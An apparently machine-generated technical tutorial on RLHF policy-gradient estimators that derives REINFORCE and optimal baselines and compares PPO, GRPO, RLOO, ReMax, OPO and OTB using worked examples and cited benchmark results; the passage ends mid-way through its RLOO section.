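# How PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and DPO relate to the exact policy gradient

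## The training objective and its exact gradient

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Pretraining fits that distribution to a very large body of writing, which makes the model good at continuing documents but not especially good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, a grader assigns each one a number, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-graded responses more probable. When the grades come from a model of human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

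Five algorithms for this step recur in the research: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), ReMax and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). All five derive from the same objective, though they look quite different. The gradient of that objective has a one-line formula but requires far too much computation to evaluate exactly. Each algorithm follows a computable substitute, so the exact gradient is the natural standard for comparing them.

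### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt $x$ is the text that the model receives. A response $y$ is what it generates in return, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1,\dots,y_T$. Generation runs one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained.

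The reward $r(x,y)$ is one number for the whole response. In RLHF it comes from a reward model, a second network fitted to human comparisons. Annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$, where $y_+$ is the preferred response, $y_-$ is the other, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the reward for $y_+$ rises relative to the reward for $y_-$. For mathematics and code, developers often use a verifier instead, which is a program that checks the final answer or runs the tests and returns 1 or 0. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same policy-gradient algorithms work with either source.

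Maximizing the reward alone tends to go wrong when a reward model supplies it. The reward model is only a fitted stand-in for human judgement, and some text that nobody would want earns a high grade from it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the remedy crucial, because without it the model's text loses coherence. The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning began:

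$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. Since both terms are averages over the same samples, the objective is also the expected value of a single shaped reward,

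$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

How large a penalty to keep depends on the grader. A verifier gives the policy less to exploit, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides that accompanies the book, that developers then often shrink the penalty or remove it. Some developers, including DeepSeek with R1, also drop the reference model, which saves the memory it would use.

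### Deriving the gradient

Take a single prompt and leave the penalty aside for a moment. The expected reward is a sum over every possible response, and only the probabilities in it depend on $\theta$:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),\qquad \nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The expression on the right is already exact, but the sum is too large to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, it has $10^{500}$ terms. We also cannot estimate it directly by sampling, because that requires weights that form a probability distribution, and the values in $\nabla\pi_\theta$ include negative numbers and add up to zero.

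The way out is the chain rule for the logarithm, known in this use as the log-derivative identity:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Substituting this into the sum puts the probability back in front of each term, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the model can generate:

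$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,s(y)\big],\qquad s(y)=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The vector $s(y)$ is the score of the response $y$ in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to the grade from a reward model. It has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. The exact gradient is the average over responses of the score multiplied by the reward.

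In this derivation, moving the gradient inside the sum can fail. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives a small counterexample. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. Its mean is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient of the mean is $1/2$, but the score is $-1/\theta$, so the formula gives $-1/2$. The step fails because changing $\theta$ changes which values can occur. A language model with a cap on response length avoids this problem because it has finitely many possible responses, and its output layer gives each one a positive probability whatever the parameters are.

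To estimate the average, sample $N$ responses from the policy and compute

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)\,s(y_i).$$

This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Statisticians call it the score-function estimator or the likelihood-ratio method. The formula doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the grader can be a reward model, a unit test or a person. An implementation sums the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, multiplies the sum by the reward, and negates the result to get a loss. Automatic differentiation then computes the gradient.

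Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress how close this is to supervised learning, which also fits a model to a given answer $y$ by stepping along $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE is supervised training on the correct responses that the model itself wrote. They conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, refining the policy gradient will not help, because there are no correct responses to reinforce.

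The expectation is over responses sampled from the current policy. After one parameter update, the batch comes from a slightly out-of-date policy. PPO and GRPO still reuse the batch, correcting for the mismatch with the importance ratio. The out-of-date policy changes with every batch, unlike the reference policy, which stays frozen for the whole run.

### One action or a sequence of actions

So far we have treated the whole response $y$ as a single action that receives one reward, which reinforcement learning calls a bandit problem. PPO was developed for long sequences of decisions, and its users describe text generation that way too. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each action changes the state only by appending that token. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets the reward in this version to 0 on every token except the last, which receives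 $r(x,y)$.

The two descriptions give the same gradient. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score of a response is the sum of its token scores, $s(y)=\sum_t s_t$ with $s_t=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. The token-level policy gradient multiplies each $s_t$ by the return $G_t$, the total reward from token $t$ onward, on the grounds that a token cannot influence rewards that came before it. When the only reward arrives at the end, $G_t=r(x,y)$ at every position, and

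$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,s_t=r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t=r(x,y)\,s(y).$$

So they agree on each sampled response, and not merely on average.

That sample-by-sample match fails in two cases. The first is discounting, common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, which multiplies a reward by some $\gamma<1$ for every step of delay. Token $t$ would then get the weight $\gamma^{T-t}r(x,y)$, so early tokens would count for less than late ones. Lambert sees no principled reason for that when the reward is a score for the complete response, and the practice in RLHF is to set $\gamma=1$. The second is reward given before the response ends, which arises when an implementation applies the KL penalty token by token. The return $G_t$ then leaves out penalties on earlier tokens, while the whole-response formula includes them. The two formulas then give different estimates on individual samples but the same estimate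 on average.

Treating each token as an action gives the same gradient as treating the whole response as one action, but the choice affects what can be subtracted from the reward. A token-level method can subtract a different expected reward at each position, which PPO's critic estimates, whereas a whole-response method subtracts the same number for every token. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary when only complete responses earn a reward.

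### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Any recipe that turns random samples into a guess $\hat g$ at the exact gradient $g$ is an estimator, and it can miss in two ways. Its bias is the distance between its average and the truth, $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g$. Its variance is the scatter of single estimates around their own average, $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2$. The mean squared error combines them:

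$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-g\|^2=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g\big\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big\|\hat g-\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\big\|^2.$$

This follows from writing $\hat g-g$ as $(\hat g-\mathbb{E}[\hat g])+(\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g)$, squaring, and taking the expectation. The cross term vanishes because the first bracket averages to zero and the second is a constant.

Using more compute to average $N$ independent estimates divides the variance by $N$ but leaves the bias unchanged. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators partly because an optimizer that follows unbiased gradients provably converges under standard conditions. Low variance helps by allowing larger steps. A biased estimator can still be useful if it has much less variance, or if it is an unbiased estimator for another objective worth pursuing. Davis and Recht interpret GRPO in roughly the second way.

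REINFORCE is unbiased by construction. Its variance for a single response is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)^2\,\|s(y)\|^2\big]-\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

and the reward enters this formula through its size. Add 10 to every reward and the best policy stays exactly the same, yet the first term can become enormous. The concern is practical. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 within one small batch, and the range was still −8.125 to 7.56 after a full pass over the data. Prompts differ in how highly even an ordinary response to them scores, and REINFORCE multiplies that irrelevant difference straight into the gradient. (The choice of prompts for each batch adds randomness of its own, which all five algorithms share.)

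### The score averages to zero

The cure rests on one fact about the score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[s(y)]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so no change of parameters can make all responses likelier at once. Now subtract a number $b$, a baseline, from the reward. If $b$ does not depend on which response came up, then

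$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,s(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,s(y)\big]-b\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]=\nabla J(\theta).$$

The baseline can depend on the prompt, the current parameters, or other responses sampled independently for the same prompt. In the token-level description it can also depend on the tokens already written, because the same proof works for the next-token distribution after any fixed prefix. It must not depend on the action whose score it multiplies, because a $b$ that varies with $y$ can't be taken out of the expectation, and $\mathbb{E}[b(y)\,s(y)]$ is not zero in general.

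The difference $r-b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much higher a response's reward is than the policy's average reward. That average is not necessarily the baseline that reduces the variance most.

The KL penalty makes the shaped reward $R$ depend on $\theta$ through $\log\pi_\theta$, which adds the term $-\beta\,s(y)$ to the derivative. This term averages to zero because the score has zero mean. The exact gradient of the full objective for one prompt is therefore $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)\,s(y)]$, the same formula with $R$ in place of $r$. Implementations estimate the penalty in several ways, and not all of them reproduce this gradient.

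### What the five algorithms sample and train

- PPO samples responses from the policy and trains two networks on them, the policy and a critic, whose predictions of the expected reward from each partial response give every token its own advantage.
- RLOO samples several responses per prompt, subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses, and trains only the policy.
- ReMax samples one response at random, generates another by always taking the most probable next token, uses the reward of that greedy response as the baseline, and trains only the policy.
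- GRPO samples a group of responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and trains only the policy, with PPO's clipped importance ratio.
- DPO samples nothing during training and fits the policy to a fixed set of preference pairs with a supervised loss, without a critic or a separate reward model.

RLOO, ReMax and GRPO are critic-free, meaning that they sample from the policy and grade the samples without training a second network. Their appeal is largely that they use less memory. PPO can require four models at once (policy, reference, reward model and critic), and the critic takes up a lot of memory because training it requires storing gradients and optimizer state as well as weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues attribute 46% of GPU memory to the critic and its training, compared with 4% for the reward model.

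DPO is RL-free in the sense that it has no loop of sampling and grading. Ahmadian and colleagues use the label more broadly, to include RAFT, which samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes on it. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, doubts that the label marks a deep divide, because one can rewrite DPO's gradient as a REINFORCE term with reward +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, times an extra weight. The algebra is right, but the derivation of the exact gradient needs responses from the current policy, and DPO's come from a stored dataset.

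### The one-logit example

A one-parameter model is enough to check most of these claims by hand. Suppose there is one prompt, and a verifier returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The pass rate, or probability that a sampled response is correct, is $p=\sigma(\theta)$, so $\theta$ is the log-odds of success (a "logit"). With no KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward, which equals $p$. Its exact gradient is the derivative of the logistic function, $p(1-p)$.

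Real models have the same structure but more parameters. Davis and Recht show that for 0/1 rewards, plain REINFORCE performs stochastic gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the questions.

The scores follow from differentiating the two log-probabilities:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p=1-p\ \text{ (correct)},\qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\log(1-p)=-p\ \text{ (wrong)}.$$

Their average is $p(1-p)+(1-p)(-p)=0$, as it must be. REINFORCE multiplies each score by the reward, so a correct response yields the estimate $1-p$ and a wrong one yields 0. For $p=0.2$:

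| Sampled response | Probability | Reward | Score | REINFORCE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Each REINFORCE estimate is either 0.8 or 0, and the average is $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0=0.16$, which equals the gradient $p(1-p)$. The variance is $0.2\times0.8^2-0.16^2=0.1024$, so the standard deviation is 0.32, twice the gradient. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the gradient requires averaging over 400 responses.

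The same numbers show why bias can be tolerable. An estimator that ignored the responses and always returned 0.1 would have a bias of −0.06, no variance and a mean squared error of 0.0036. REINFORCE with one response has a mean squared error of 0.1024, and it needs an average over 29 responses to do better than the constant.

The exact gradient is also small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. It peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and falls to 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so a prompt that the model almost always fails changes this parameter as little as one it almost always solves.

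With a baseline of 0.5 subtracted from the reward at $p=0.2$, a correct response gives $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. A wrong response, which gave 0 without the baseline, now gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.2)=0.1$, so it also pushes $\theta$ upward. The average is still $0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.1=0.16$, but the single estimates of 0.4 and 0.1 are much closer to the exact gradient than 0.8 and 0 were.

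## How a baseline reduces variance, and which baseline is best

Since no constant baseline adds bias, we can choose among constants by variance alone.

### The variance-minimizing constant

Take one prompt and one response sampled from the current policy. Let $R$ be the shaped reward, which is just $r$ when there is no KL penalty. The estimate is $(R-b)\,s$, and its variance is

$$V(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|\nabla J\|^2=V(0)-2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2.$$

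This is a parabola in $b$, and its derivative is zero at

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

The best constant is a weighted average of the rewards, where the weight of a response is the squared length of its score vector. Responses with long scores count for more because the same gap between $R$ and $b$ moves the estimate further. Completing the square gives the price of any other choice:

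$$V(b)=V(b^*)+\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,(b-b^*)^2.$$

So a baseline reduces variance only if it is closer to $b^*$ than zero is. When $b^*$ is positive, a baseline above $2b^*$ gives higher variance than no baseline.

The usual choice is the expected reward. Since $\mathbb{E}[R\|s\|^2]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ plus a covariance,

$$b^*-\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\|s\|^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

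The expected reward is optimal exactly when the reward and the squared score norm are uncorrelated. Otherwise it adds $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\|s\|^2)^2/\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ to the variance.

Researchers took about twenty years to reach these results. In 1984, Richard Sutton proposed the average reward as a baseline but gave no analytical argument for it. Williams proved that a baseline adds no bias, but in 1992 he still saw no grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Peter Dayan had already found the optimal baseline for the case of two actions, in work published in 1991. It weights each action's mean reward by the probability of the *other* action, and it beat the average reward in his experiments.

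Work on language models, such as *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), credits the general formula to Weaver and Tao's *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013, first appeared in 2001). The weighted condition is a step in that paper's argument, but its theorem supports the plain average. Weaver and Tao studied an agent that acts indefinitely and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, each action's score multiplies a long sum of rewards, most of which arrive too late to depend on that action, so the correlation becomes negligible and the best constant approaches the average reward. In their three-state test system, the best constant rose from about 0.6 of the average at $\gamma=0.4$ to very near the average at $\gamma=0.99$. A language model that earns one reward at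 the end of one response has no such unrelated rewards, so the theorem doesn't justify the plain average there.

In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) gave the formula for $b^*$ and showed that the excess variance grows with the square of the baseline's distance from $b^*$. They treated the baseline as a control variate, a standard simulation technique that reduces the variance of an estimate by subtracting a correlated random quantity with a known mean. Here that quantity is $b\,s$, which has mean zero. They concluded that the average reward is a good baseline if the reward and the squared score are nearly independent, but can be a poor one otherwise.

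### Two possible outcomes

The one-logit example is an extreme case of "otherwise". The squared score is $(1-p)^2$ for a correct response and $p^2$ for a wrong one, so $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=p(1-p)$ and $\mathbb{E}[r s^2]=p(1-p)^2$. Hence $b^*=1-p$, which is also what Dayan's rule gives. With that baseline a correct response yields $p\,(1-p)$ and a wrong one yields $(1-p)\,p$. Both equal the exact gradient, the variance is zero, and for any other constant

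$$V(b)=p(1-p)\,\big(b-(1-p)\big)^2.$$

| Baseline | Variance at $p=0.2$ | Variance at $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1024 | 0.0064 |
| 0.5 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Expected reward, $p$ | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
| Optimal, $1-p$ | 0 | 0 |

The expected-reward baseline nearly halves the variance at $p=0.2$ but multiplies it by nine at $p=0.8$. Without a baseline, a correct response at $p=0.8$ gives a gradient estimate of 0.2 and a wrong one gives 0. Subtracting 0.8 from the reward changes these estimates to 0.04 and 0.64, so most samples give a quarter of the exact gradient and about one in five gives four times the exact gradient. In this example, the expected-reward baseline reduces the variance only when the pass rate is below 2/3.

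### Many possible outcomes

If language models behaved like this, RLOO and GRPO would have a poor baseline on every easy prompt, because both compare a response's reward with an average of rewards. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only one correct response and one wrong one. The rarer of the two has a much larger score norm, so the reward can be predicted from the norm alone.

Give every possible response a logit of its own instead, with the probabilities following from a softmax. The score of a response $y$ is then a vector with 1 in the position of $y$ and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of all probabilities, and its squared length is

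$$\|s(y)\|^2=1-2\pi(y)+\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^2.$$

With two responses of probability 0.8 and 0.2, the squared norms are 0.08 and 1.28, a factor of sixteen apart, and $b^*$ is again 0.2. With 1,000 equally likely responses, of which 800 are correct, the pass rate is still 0.8, but every squared norm is 0.999. The weights are therefore equal, and $b^*$ is the expected reward. Subtracting it cuts the variance from about 0.80 to 0.16, whereas subtracting the expected reward in the one-logit example raised the variance ninefold. Unlike in that example, no constant baseline brings the variance close to zero.

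Real models lie between these cases. Almost every long response has a tiny probability, which tends to make the weights equal, but responses share parameters and differ in length and in the probabilities the model assigned to their tokens, so their score norms do vary. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the distance between $b^*$ and the expected reward is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the relative spread of $\|s\|^2$ (its standard deviation divided by its mean). At a pass rate of 0.8, the reward's standard deviation is 0.4. If the relative spread is 25%, the two baselines differ by at most 0.1, and using the expected reward raises the variance by roughly a tenth at worst. Whether a better baseline is worth pursuing depends largely on the size of that spread and whether $\|s\|^2$ correlates with the reward.

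### Cheap substitutes for the score norm

Computing $b^*$ directly requires the gradient norm of each response separately, whereas training normally needs only the gradient of the batch. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, call this impractical and replace the norm with something free. If the scores of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and their norms follow the same distribution, then $\|s\|^2$ grows in proportion to the length $l$ of the response, and for a group of $K$ responses

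$$\hat b=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} l_i\,r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} l_i}.$$

For a correct response (reward 1) of 500 tokens and a wrong one (reward 0) of 1,500, weighting the rewards by length gives a baseline of 0.25 instead of the plain mean of 0.5. OPO combines this length-weighted baseline with strictly on-policy training, meaning one update per batch of fresh samples.

To test the baseline, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions and then trained it with either OPO or on-policy GRPO, using 8 responses per question and no KL penalty. Single-attempt accuracy was 95.26% for OPO and 95.10% for GRPO on MATH-500, 68.50% and 67.96% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and 50.00% and 50.21% on AIME 2025. The largest gap was in the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, 85.33% for OPO and 81.33% for GRPO, but a year of AIME has only 30 problems, so that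 is a difference of about one problem. GRPO, unlike OPO, also divides by the group's standard deviation, so these differences can't be attributed to the baseline alone. In a separate comparison, making GRPO strictly on-policy raised its single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points, more than OPO gained over on-policy GRPO.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) also disputes OPO's assumption that longer responses have a larger squared score norm, which the paper calls energy. Its estimates for many responses show that energy varied widely among responses of the same length, and that longer responses to the same prompt tended to have less energy than shorter ones.

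Their estimate comes from the softmax formula above, applied to the next-token distribution at each position $t$:

$$\hat w_t=1-2\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A token that the model was nearly certain of gets a weight near 0. The probabilities are already available from running the model forward, so no extra gradient computation is necessary. For the final layer the substitution is well founded: the gradient's norm there is the norm of the logit gradient times the length of the hidden state, which modern architectures hold roughly constant. For the remaining layers Li and colleagues assume that the same proportionality carries over.

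They then let the baseline change from token to token. The realized energy $W_t=\sum_{j\le t}\|s_j\|^2$ adds up the squared token scores so far, and the Optimal Token Baseline (OTB) at position $t$ is

$$B_t^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t\,W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]},$$

with $G_t$ the return from token $t$ onward. When the only reward comes at the end, $B_t^*$ moves only because the weights do.

The "optimal" formula for $B_t$ is better understood as a plausible heuristic than as an exact solution to the minimization. The $B_t$ that minimizes variance contains the inner product of every pair of token scores, which would require storing a vector as large as the model for each token. Li and colleagues remove those terms by assuming that token scores within a response point in broadly similar directions. But the score has zero mean, so each of these inner products averages exactly zero over the policy's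 samples, and positive values must be balanced by negative ones. Stopping the sum at $t$ also assumes that the remaining energy is about the same for all responses to a prompt. Their own measurements cast doubt on this, since the ranking of responses by energy at token 100 had reshuffled by token 600.

It did well as a heuristic. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems directly and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them by writing and running Python code. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and reported each method's peak score. "Whole-response energy" below is their estimate of $b^*$ itself, with one baseline for all tokens.

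| Method | Direct, AIME 2025 | Direct, AIME 2024 | With code, AIME 2025 | With code, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.31 | 31.35 | 18.54 | 27.60 |
| RLOO | 24.38 | 28.96 | 20.10 | 25.00 |
| OPO | 27.29 | 35.31 | 20.83 | 29.90 |
| Whole-response energy | 30.10 | 33.13 | 21.15 | 30.63 |
| OTB | 30.31 | 37.29 | 28.13 | 41.46 |

OTB's gains over RLOO are far larger than expected from a 10% reduction in variance. This is partly because the other runs collapsed, with a sudden surge in gradient norm and a fall in scores, while the OTB runs stayed stable and so had more time to reach a high peak score.

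With OTB, groups of 4 responses performed about as well as groups of 32, and total token use fell by 66.03% in the direct setting and 68.32% with code. This is a weaker result than OTB with 4 responses matching GRPO with 32 would be, because the comparison used OTB at both group sizes.

### When the baseline includes the response's own reward

$B_t^*$ adds no bias because it is an expectation, so it cannot depend on the particular response whose score it multiplies. In practice, Li and colleagues replace the expectations with sums over the group. Those sums, like OPO's, include the response's own reward and weight, so the baseline depends on that response and the gradient estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

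With equal weights, a response's own reward enters the group mean with weight $1/N$, so the expected estimate is $(1-1/N)$ times the exact gradient. This bias is mild because it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Li and colleagues describe the bias of their weighted version as negligible and of order $1/N$, like that of the group mean.

In the one-logit example, we can compute the expected estimate by using the true squared scores as weights and averaging over every possible group of four. At $p=0.5$ the weights are equal, and the expected estimate is 75% of the exact gradient, as it is with the plain group mean. At $p=0.2$ or $p=0.8$ it is 53% (0.084, compared with an exact gradient of 0.16). A rare response has a large weight, so it moves the baseline toward its own reward, which removes much of its contribution to the estimate. With groups of 16 at these same values of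 $p$, the expected estimate is 91% of the exact gradient, compared with 94% for the group mean.

The practical version is therefore biased. The bias decreases as the group grows, but it can be substantial with four responses. Because the shrinkage differs between prompts, it also changes how much each prompt contributes to a batch, and therefore the direction of the step. Response weights in a real language model are less uneven than sixteen to one, so the effect there is probably much closer to the uniform factor $(1-1/N)$.

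The bias is avoidable. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, leave the response out of its own baseline:

$$\hat b_i=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\|s_j\|^2R_j}{\sum_{j\ne i}\|s_j\|^2}.$$

The other responses are independent samples, so the expected estimate is the exact gradient for any group size. This baseline equals RLOO's when the score norms are equal, and also in groups of two, where the single remaining weight cancels. Huang and colleagues use the shaped reward $R$ throughout, since the optimal baseline for the penalized objective has to average the penalty along with the reward. They also compute the score norm of each response instead of using a proxy, a computation that OPO and OTB were designed to avoid.

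They measured the noise directly while training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, as the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of the gradient:

| Method | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|
| PPO | 17,400 |
| RLOO | 16,700 |
| ReMax | 16,300 |
| GRPO | 14,300 |
| Weighted leave-one-out | 13,400 |

Plain REINFORCE in the one-logit example at $p=0.2$ has a ratio of 4. The comparison with RLOO is the most informative because both baselines exclude the response they are applied to and differ only in their weights. Weighting by score norm lowered the ratio by about 20%, a useful but modest reduction. The weighted baseline had the highest accuracy of the five methods on all four test sets, by margins of 0.3 to 2.5 points. The 2.5-point margin was on AMC23, where it equals one problem out of 40.

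Huang and colleagues pair the baseline with a learning rate that rises when the gradient is less noisy. The combination raised GSM8K accuracy further, from 85.90% to 87.19%, but lowered the OlympiadBench score from 25.74% to 24.55%.

### Effects that variance does not capture

A baseline can reduce noise without changing the expected gradient, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that we also need to consider how each update affects later data. In reinforcement learning the current policy generates the next samples, so an unlucky update also changes what the learner sees next.

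Comparing $b^*+\varepsilon$ with $b^*-\varepsilon$ tests this cleanly, because the parabola gives both baselines the same variance. Chung and colleagues did so on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action less than 1% of the time. They used the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. For a sampled action $a$, this amounts to adding a multiple of $(r-b)/\pi(a)$ to its logit. With the baseline at $b^*+1/2$, all fifteen runs moved toward the best action. With $b^*-1/2$, and also with $b^*$ itself, some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7.

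The baseline affects the sign of $r-b$. With a low baseline, $r-b$ is positive for almost every sampled action, so the update makes that action more probable even if it is a poor one, and the policy soon samples little else. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most sampled actions become less probable and the policy keeps trying alternatives. Chung and colleagues proved that in some three-action problems the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while another baseline with *more* variance leads to the best policy with certainty. This safe baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so every update raises the probability of the best action, whichever action was sampled.

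The expected reward looks like a better baseline in this respect. As training succeeds, good actions become common and their scores shrink, so the covariance between reward and squared score turns negative and the expected reward rises above $b^*$. In the one-logit example, this happens once $p$ passes 0.5. This offset, which raised the variance at $p=0.8$, also makes the policy commit more slowly.

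*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that, with a suitable learning rate, subtracting the expected reward makes the natural policy gradient converge to the best action with probability 1, with an error that shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Without a baseline, it can converge to a suboptimal action, because each time that action is sampled its logit rises by a roughly constant amount, and its probability approaches 1 exponentially fast. With the baseline, an action's updates fade as it comes to dominate, because its reward and the expected reward become nearly equal. Reduced variance can't explain the convergence, because the variance is unbounded both with and without the baseline. In the one-logit example, the natural-gradient estimate with the expected reward subtracted has variance $(1-2p)^2/(p(1-p))$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches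 0 or 1. Mei and colleagues attribute the benefit to less aggressive updates.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The proofs concern the natural gradient, which rescales updates by a factor that grows without bound as an action's probability approaches zero. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues proved convergence in the two-action case, but in their simulations with a negative baseline, the policy could still stay near the wrong action for a long time. In a maze with several goals, where the policy was trained with the natural gradient, low baselines made it deterministic sooner, and the lowest left it unable to reach any goal.

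In the language-model experiments, Hao and colleagues found that OPO kept the policy's outputs more varied than GRPO did, as expected of a method that commits more slowly, but they had also dropped GRPO's normalization. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse of their comparison runs to gradient variance. Neither experiment changed the baseline while holding the variance fixed, so neither can separate the effect of lower variance from that of slower commitment.

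## RLOO and ReMax as unbiased estimators without a critic

The expected reward is a sensible baseline, but it is unknown, differs between prompts and changes with every policy update. PPO trains a critic to predict it. RLOO and ReMax instead generate extra responses and use their rewards as the baseline, which adds no bias to the gradient.

### Leaving each response out of its own baseline

For one prompt, RLOO samples $G$ responses independently from the current policy and computes

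$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\big)\,s_i,\qquad \bar R_{-i}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j,$$

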